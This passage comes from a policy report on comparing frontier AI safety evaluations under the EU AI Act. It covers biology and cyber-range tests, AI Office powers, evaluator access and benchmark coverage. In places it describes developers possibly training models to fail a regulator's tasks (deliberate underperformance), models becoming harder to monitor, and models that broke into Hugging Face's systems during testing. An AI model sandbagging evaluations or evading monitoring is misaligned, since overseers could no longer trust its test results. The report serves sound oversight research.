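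The comparisons may also be short-lived because developers are dropping some of their tests. OpenAI is retiring two biological tests because it found weaknesses in them. In one, the name of a variable hinted that each problem had only one right answer. The other graded designs against a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory results. OpenAI may retire two more tests, on which its models may now score too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA screening test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work. Replacing a bad test is sensible, but an official who tracks both companies will then have to start the comparison again.

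### What the companies' risk levels mean

An official could compare the companies' conclusions instead of their scores. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them.

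OpenAI and Anthropic classify GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 as above these thresholds, but largely as a precaution. OpenAI believes further laboratory studies might change its conclusion, and Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. An official can learn from the two labels that neither company could rule out serious help to a novice, but not which model would help more.

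At the next level up, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Anthropic's CB-2 level means a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists on a well-funded team. Both companies conclude that their models fall short, but for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's marks on both automated tests for this level, but Anthropic relied on human testers, who found that the model rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement.

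Anthropic may well be right to trust its experts over a score, since a computer test of protein shells is far removed from building a weapon. But a regulator can't easily compare one company's scores with another company's expert opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, discusses Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

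Other developers use still different labels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risks against "critical" and "tracked" capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added the tracked levels in an April 2026 update to its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts CBRN under "dual-use capabilities". Common names would help readers find the matching results in each report, but to make those results comparable, the companies would also have to agree on what a model must do to reach each level.

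### GovAI's proposals

GovAI makes nine recommendations. One of its five priorities is for developers to use a standard format to report "uplift", which is how much a model improves people's ability to do biological work that could cause harm.

Uplift is hard to compare because it's a difference between two measurements, and developers can choose both. Suppose volunteers with Larch 3 complete 60% of the steps in a harmless practice project. Others complete 55% with an older chatbot, 40% with only the internet, and 30% with only the tools that existed in 2021. Larch could correctly report an uplift of 5, 20 or 30 points.

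The baselines in this example are realistic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the Code, measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Gupta and colleagues compare access to a model with access to public tools alone. Anthropic asked biological and chemical experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

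A useful standard format would therefore require developers to report who the participants were, which tools the comparison group had, how graders scored the work and what result would have counted as worrying. These are close to the differences that Gupta and colleagues list. Developers should also have to report each group's results separately, so that an official can recalculate the uplift against another baseline.

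Another of GovAI's priorities is for developers to map each capability threshold to a named response. If Larch's threshold triggered a filter on biology questions and a competitor's triggered a delay in release, an official could at least compare what the two companies do when a model reaches their thresholds. GovAI also wants developers to set up processes to monitor, escalate and report biological incidents after release, and to evaluate the risks of "trusted access" programmes.

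Anthropic runs such a programme for vetted life scientists. They can use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, while the public gets Fable 5.1 with stricter ones. The two models have the same underlying abilities, so one capability score would describe both, even though they create different risks.

The remaining priority is to report how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. OpenAI's jailbreak test, for example, includes biological prompts, but OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks specifically to break earlier GPT models. A competitor's model might resist them only because they were written for a different target.

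Developers could adopt much of this on their own, but GovAI notes that some of its recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### What earlier audits found

In 2025 researchers mostly asked whether developers reported enough, rather than whether the reported numbers were comparable. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares existing company practices with the Code's safety and security measures. Such a mapping can show that two companies both use red-teaming, but not whether their red teams would find the same problems.

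Developers differed widely in what they reported. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic, a moderate level of detail for Google DeepMind and nothing for DeepSeek. The institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to report a trial that measured uplift with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unsafeguarded version of Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With such small groups, one unusually skilled participant could noticeably change the result.

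By November, an updated entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed OpenAI's new protocol test and outside testing by SecureBio. The institute's separate table on elicitation lists developers' methods but not how much each method raised a score.

In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade reports. Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were weaker on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions.

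Elicitation is still a weak point in developers' reports in 2026. OpenAI introduces its dangerous-capability tests by saying it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Anthropic gives exact time and token limits for the tests it ran with Dyno, but not for the virology test, the only one where a reader could have compared those limits with OpenAI's.

If both companies had followed STREAM closely, readers might know why their virology scores differ. The AAV results still wouldn't be comparable, because two developers can meet all of STREAM's 28 criteria with entirely different tests.

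### How developers describe their own compliance

OpenAI published its own account, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In it, the company points to its extensive testing before release, its system cards, its network of outside red-teamers and its governance frameworks. It also says it has worked with the US and UK government institutes and an industry body on clearer evaluation standards. It wants rules to be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to adapt.

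The account contains no test results. It describes procedures, which is understandable, since procedures are mostly what the Code requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more detail. The company sets performance levels in advance that may indicate a new risk tier, and treats the result of each capability test as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That is a sensible way to decide about one model, but an outsider could see two careful companies draw different conclusions from the same scores.

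Anthropic has a similar document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that automated biological tests are necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

Both developers acknowledge limits to comparing scores. OpenAI warns that safety scores in its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic explains that its figures for competitors' models generally come from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. The AI Office will need more than published cards to compare scores, since OpenAI can't directly compare some of its own from one card to the next.

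### What the AI Office can see and the public can't

The comparisons above are possible only because OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more than the Code requires. The Code requires them to publish only a high-level summary, and only in some cases, and that summary could have left out every score in this section. The public can therefore compare only the companies that choose to publish their scores, and only for as long as they keep doing so.

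The AI Office is in a better position because it receives Model Reports with all relevant results and details of scoring and elicitation. For the virology test, it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic which version of each model they tested, how much reasoning they allowed and whether the model could use tools. It could also ask for the result on each of the 322 questions, with refusals marked. Officials could then score refusals the same way for both models and compare them question by question.

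The Office would also need staff who understand virology, because a refusal or a vague answer can be hard to classify. Outsiders could not check the result unless the Office published its comparison.

Full access to the paperwork would help less with the expert ratings. Officials could read the conversations and the graders' notes, but they couldn't tell whether the experts who gave Mythos 5.1 a 2 would have given GPT-6 Astra the same. They also couldn't convert one company's AAV score into the other's, because Mythos 5.1 wasn't given the 5,000 examples that GPT-6 Astra could learn from. To compare the models on that task, somebody would have to give both the same sequences, examples and computing power.

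## Can outside evaluators and the AI Office produce comparable results themselves?

Outside evaluators can produce comparable results if the same team runs the same procedure on every developer's model. The team then tests Larch 3 and its competitor on the same tasks, with the same tools, budget and scoring rule, and the two companies don't have to agree on anything. NIST's tests on secret data work this way. For the risks the Code covers, the best examples come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has run models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same simulated computer network. The EU's AI Office has had the power to run such tests since August 2026, but by early December it had announced none.

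### Several models on one network

UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over from an initial point of entry. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours to complete, UK AISI estimates. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

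These figures come from one evaluator and one network, so an official can compare them far more easily than the biology scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But with only ten attempts per model, chance can produce a large gap. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on every attempt, one would finish at least three successes ahead about one time in four. Six successes against three is therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos version is better than GPT-5.5. The average number of completed steps makes better use of each attempt because it also counts partial progress.

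UK AISI has also used The Last Ones to test models that anyone can download. The Code's exemption from security measures depends on comparisons with such models, and a government institute, unlike the developer, has nothing to gain from a low score.

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for a harder network, Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

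The test clearly separates the older model from the two newer ones, but it can't rank the newer ones because both got a perfect score. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. All three models are OpenAI's, so Zero Energy doesn't yet compare developers.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If every model had the same extra access, the error probably had little effect on their ranking, but it made the network easier to attack than the institute intended. The error therefore matters most to anyone asking whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company.

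The error will also affect later comparisons. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it expects to test other companies' models. If it corrects the error first, a model from Anthropic or Google would face a harder test than OpenAI's models did. To keep the results comparable, the institute would have to rerun OpenAI's models on the corrected test or leave the error in place.

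### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, besides fines. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to take measures, which Stan notes go as far as restricting a model's access to the market.

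According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can run an evaluation if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before it asks for access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

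The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can request access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it. It can request any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a deadline and a minimum connection speed. A slow connection would limit how many runs an evaluator could finish.

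The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, which is useful for comparisons. If Larch could read the Office's test questions in its logs, the Office could no longer safely use them on Larch 4, and Larch would know more about the test than its competitor.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the list of access methods when the rules were still a draft. It argued that some systemic risks don't show up when evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. It also thought that a detailed list would reduce the chance of long court battles over what the Commission may ask for.

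The regulation contains no test or scoring rule, and it doesn't require the Commission to test different companies' models in the same way. The AI Office could choose to do so, but Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Office would probably need separate grounds for each model. An investigation of one systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, would be the most natural basis for a series of identical tests.

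In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, so a poor result on a common test would not be enough by itself.

The Office also has outside help through its CBRN contract with the consortium that includes GovAI and SecureBio, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that in 2025 the Office asked a network of evaluators to peer-review outside assessments of models in preparation for the new rules.

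### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each letter was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

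Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview that appeared in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor models after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

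Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but notes that the Commission has not published a full list. Euractiv asked all three companies, as well as Meta and Mistral, but none replied immediately.

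The Commission has not published the questions or the answers either, so outsiders don't know whether it asked for test scores, let alone task-by-task results. None of the topics Virkkunen listed would require either. If a company ignores a simple request, the Commission has to send a second one before it can fine the company.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions may well improve safety, but the answers would not show which company's model is more capable.

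Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with its own evaluations.

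### A score for the evaluator

The AI Office has also started working on who should carry out the outside evaluations that the Code requires unless an exemption applies. It is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited people with a record of high-quality evaluations or influential work on AI governance. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them discussed its proposal online on 15 July.

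The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office's report of 21 October, sets out the qualifications and independence the Office looks for in evaluators. They should know the relevant field, such as virology or network security, and have the skills to evaluate a model's systemic risks. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

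Participants responded positively overall, but they asked the Office to clarify how the scoring would work and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Both are hard to score. For example, a small nonprofit that gets a third of its income from Larch might depend heavily on the company, while a large consulting firm could earn more from Larch and barely notice losing the contract. The Office answered at the workshop and in writing, but describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

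A system for scoring evaluators would hold them to a common standard, but it wouldn't standardise their tests. If Larch and its competitor hired different top-scoring organisations, those organisations could still build different tests, and the AI Office couldn't compare the results.

The scores could still help indirectly. Weak evaluators often fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, so a minimum standard would remove one cause of misleadingly low results. If only a handful of organisations reached the top score, each would probably test several developers' models and could reuse its own tasks across them.

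The scoring system doesn't cover the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations under Article 92. The implementing regulation has separate rules for them. The Commission selects them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or from the scientific panel, and developers can object if they think an expert isn't independent or competent.

### How much access do evaluators get?

Equally good evaluators can get different results if one company gives them more access than another. The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in each case. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access and match them to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

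| Level | What the evaluator gets | Standard in the Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black-box"), with minimal information about the model | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal values ("grey-box"), with substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning ("white-box"), with comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

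The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If the AI Office accepted that interpretation, a developer could offer AL1 for a low-risk update and still comply.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Some evaluators get no access before release, others less than a week, and a few more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator had five days with Larch 3 and five weeks with a competitor's model, the competitor's model might score higher just because the evaluator had more time with it.

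More access also creates risks. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its design, and one who works for several companies could accidentally pass knowledge between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. The researchers think companies can manage these problems with access controls, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person, as other industries do.

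The access levels would be most useful for comparisons as labels on scores. A reader who sees "55%, AL1" beside "70%, AL3" knows that the gap may come from the difference in access, but can't tell from the labels how large the gap would have been at equal access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 two developers began giving outsiders far more access than a normal test requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

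OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These terms limited what METR could publish in its first report under the Anthropic arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material.

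METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before the team moved in, that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses the ties, and it shares a research centre with staff of AI laboratories. The published disagreement counts somewhat against Gyges, since an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have kept quiet. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted it voluntarily, whereas a developer that refuses the AI Office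 access under Article 92 risks a fine.

An evaluator embedded in one company learns a lot about it, but that doesn't automatically make the company comparable with others. METR, unusually, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle run the same tests on both companies' models. Publishing the results side by side would be harder, since each company can ask for redactions and Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep information from its competitors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

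The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 lists open questions about almost every part of the arrangement. They include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, and on what grounds and for how long a company may redact or delay a report. Others are who should grade the evaluators, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. The list doesn't include whether embedded evaluators at different companies should use the same tests.

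### One pipeline for nine developers

An evaluator can avoid negotiating for access by testing only what the public can use. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which takes this approach. The index tests 18 models from nine developers on 1,188 questions and requests from 19 public benchmarks, sorted into the Code's four risks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

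The researchers first tested models on each item as published, but left those results out of the final score because models may have seen the items in training. They then changed each item in several ways, for example by rewording it or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they had another language model turn the item into a realistic work situation with documents and an earlier conversation. The average score covers all the changed versions, while the worst-case score counts only a model's lowest score on each item.

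| Model | Original items | Work situations | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 79.4 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 74.4 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Every model goes through the same pipeline, so a gap in this table can't come from one company's choice of questions or grader. But the size of the gap still depends on the researchers' choice of items and scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 14 points on the original items and by 39 in the work situations. Gemma and Llama tie on the average, but Gemma is 14 points ahead in the worst case. The dashboard lets users switch between average and worst-case scoring.

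Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a separate index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose Larch 3 has a safety score of 73 and a capability of 60, while a small model has a safety score of 36 and a capability of 10. With w = 0, Larch 3 scores higher, 73 to 36. With w = 0.5, it scores lower, 54 to 57, because the small model behaves badly but can't do much harm. The formula doesn't show which weight is right, and a regulator would have to defend the one it chose.

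Two language models graded the answers that had no fixed key, and they agreed with human graders almost as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models' agreement with human graders was 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the two humans. The changed items are a bigger concern. A human checker found that only 83% of a sample of 96 still tested the same harm as the original, and only half of those on harmful manipulation did.

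The index also measures something different from UK AISI's network tests. Most of its items test whether a model agrees to do something harmful or behaves badly under pressure, while the Code's risk tiers mainly concern what a model can do once somebody gets round its refusals. So a high grade for Larch 3 would not show that the model is below a given risk tier. The 18 models do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1. Emmerson and colleagues state that the index does not measure legal compliance or give a complete picture of systemic risk. Users of the index may not realise this, since only 10 of the 21 people in a small survey said they understood what the score does not represent.

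### What still stands in the way

It is hard for outside evaluators to get access that is both deep and equal across developers. The EuroSafeAI researchers could treat every model alike because they used the public versions, but safeguards can hide what those models are able to do. UK AISI tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which only the developer can arrange for a closed model. If one developer agrees to this and another doesn't, UK AISI has to leave out the second developer's model or test it with the safeguards on. The AI Office is better placed because it can require the same access from every developer that offers a model in the EU.

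The AI Office also has difficulty finding evaluators who are both experienced and independent. When the Commission appoints an expert under Article 92, it has to take into account any contracts the expert has had with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that has tested all the leading models is the best qualified to compare them, but it usually has contracts with the companies that make them. SecureBio, for example, evaluates models for Anthropic and belongs to the consortium with the AI Office contract. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such organisations. The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has worked for it before, which could discourage it from using the same team every year, even though keeping the same team would make the results more consistent.

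Confidentiality limits who can learn from a comparison. Experts appointed by the Commission must protect business secrets, and the Commission itself generally can't disclose such secrets during proceedings. It could probably publish a ranking or the number of tasks solved without revealing much. But if it withheld the test conditions, other researchers couldn't verify the results.

Developers also largely decide when outsiders first see a model. The article in Huxiu argues that companies could dispute whether the Act's duties apply to an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing. Stan, by contrast, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't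 expressly settle the matter.

If the narrower reading is right, the Office could demand access to Larch 3 only once it was on sale. The Office could still run the same test on Larch 3 and its competitor, but people would already be using both models by the time it had the results. A model that Larch used only inside the company might never be part of the comparison.

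## Should regulators prescribe one common test?

The AI Office can already give different models the same test, one investigation at a time. It could also have every developer run the same tasks under the same conditions before each release. A revised Code could contain such a test, or the Commission could request a harmonised standard for it. There is a good case for a common test of a few abilities, above all hacking, as long as developers also continue their own evaluations. Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem since at least 2013, and their experience somewhat supports this mixed approach.

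### What a common test would add

A common test would treat companies more equally. Suppose Larch 3 and a competitor's model are equally good at hacking. The competitor's engineers spend three months on elicitation and find that their model has reached a tier that requires expensive safeguards. Larch's engineers spend two weeks, get a lower score and release Larch 3 without those safeguards. Unless the AI Office notices the difference in effort, only the more careful company has to add the safeguards.

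A common test would also let regulators enforce a score limit. If the AI Office required extra safeguards for any model that solved 70% of its developer's own hacking tasks, Larch could stay below the limit by writing harder tasks.

A common test would also give developers less room to choose a convenient method. Suppose Larch has five defensible ways to run its test, and their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. If Larch always reports the lowest score, it will be about 6 points too low on average. This can happen without cheating, because the engineers may sincerely prefer the method that gave the lowest score.

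Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the discretion the AI Act leaves to AI companies, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken its limits on AI agents.

### Objections and replies

Developers can train for a test once they know what is in it. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Such training raises scores, but on a test for dangerous abilities a developer would rather have a low score. Larch might train its model to refuse or fail tasks resembling the regulator's, without changing its underlying ability.

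Secret questions make this harder, and NIST already hides the data in its evaluation programme from developers. But outside experts can't find mistakes in an answer key they haven't seen, and a model may recognise the style of the tasks even if nobody leaks them. Replacing some of the tasks every year would help, because the regulator could then publish the retired ones.

A fixed test also goes out of date. Once every new model solves 98% of the tasks, a regulator can learn very little from the scores. But if the regulator writes a new test, it can no longer compare this year's models with last year's. A linked question bank, in which each test shares some tasks with the one before, lets the regulator update the test and still compare models across years.

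Suppose the 2027 test contains 100 tasks from 2026 and 100 new, harder ones. Larch 3 solved 60% of the old tasks in 2026, and Larch 4 now solves 70% of them and 50% of the new ones. A regulator can compare the two models on the old tasks. Larch 4's scores also show that 50% on the new tasks corresponds to roughly 70% on the old ones, though the regulator would want to check this with several models. In 2028, the regulator can drop the 2026 tasks and use the ones added in 2027 to link that year's test to the previous one.

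Each conversion adds some error. If each is off by about 3 points at random, a comparison across five of them is off by about 7 (3 × √5). Leaked tasks would distort the comparison more. If Larch 4 solved 80% of the old tasks partly because it had memorised some of them, the new tasks would look harder than they are, and the regulator would overrate later models.

Another objection is that uniform conditions understate what some models can do. A standard scaffold may suit Larch 3 and hamper its competitor, and criminals won't limit themselves to that scaffold. Developers could therefore report two scores on the same tasks, one under fixed conditions and one using their own best elicitation methods.

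| | Larch 3 | Competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 48% | 50% |
| Developer's best elicitation | 55% | 70% |

An official who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the competitor's model is far more capable. The top row suggests that Larch may instead have put less work into elicitation. The competitor's model may also work badly with the standard scaffold. Having both scores doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it helps the official decide what to ask Larch. Decisions about safeguards should use the higher score.

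For safety, whether a model has reached a dangerous level matters more than how it ranks against others. If all five models on the market can take over a hospital's network, knowing that Larch 3 is the weakest of the five at hacking doesn't help the hospital. But under the Code, each developer defines its own levels and decides how to measure them. A regulator that wants the same level to apply to everyone therefore needs a common way of measuring it. It also needs evidence about what a score means outside the test, which no test can provide by itself.

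### Do suitable tests exist?

Prandi and colleagues examined whether the benchmarks that developers already use cover the risks in the Code. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five widely used benchmarks. They also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

The researchers then labelled the questions using the Code's list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (things a model tends to do). A question could have several labels. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers used it to label the full set.

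On average, 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions were about a model's tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. The researchers also used their own judgement to group the labels under the Code's four risks, because the Code doesn't say which capabilities belong to which risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
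|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The six benchmarks also contain no questions on whether a model colludes or comes into conflict with other AI systems.

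The 88.2% figure is misleading. Most of it comes from questions on hallucination and bias, and the researchers note that many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions that a model might get wrong. They also added up labels, so a question with two relevant labels counted twice. The 813 questions on misalignment, which make up nearly all of the loss-of-control row, mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

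The figures for hacking and weapons are low partly because of the choice of benchmarks. The researchers' survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which aren't among the six benchmarks in the study. The study shows that the best-known general benchmarks wouldn't cover the Code's risks if a regulator prescribed them, but it doesn't show that more specialised tests are missing.

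Several public hacking tests already existed in 2025, and UK AISI has its simulated networks. DualChem now covers chemical risk. The EuroSafeAI index covers all four risks, but it mostly tests whether a model agrees to do harm, not whether it could escape its overseers' control if it tried. A regulator could therefore prescribe a reasonable hacking test fairly soon, but a test for loss of control still needs a lot of research.

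Prandi and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with either a "CoP-Bench" that gives balanced coverage to every capability and propensity on the Code's list, or a set of specialised tests, which they think may be more practical. Specialised tests also seem safer, because a single average could hide the danger in a model that is harmless in 21 categories but dangerous in the 22nd. The researchers advise regulators not to rely too heavily on either kind of standardised benchmark, and to consider red-teaming and monitoring too.

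### How much testing can a regulator demand?

EU law also limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and no more burdensome than the aim justifies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to model evaluations. Mougan and Morlock work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper draws on workshops the Office held.

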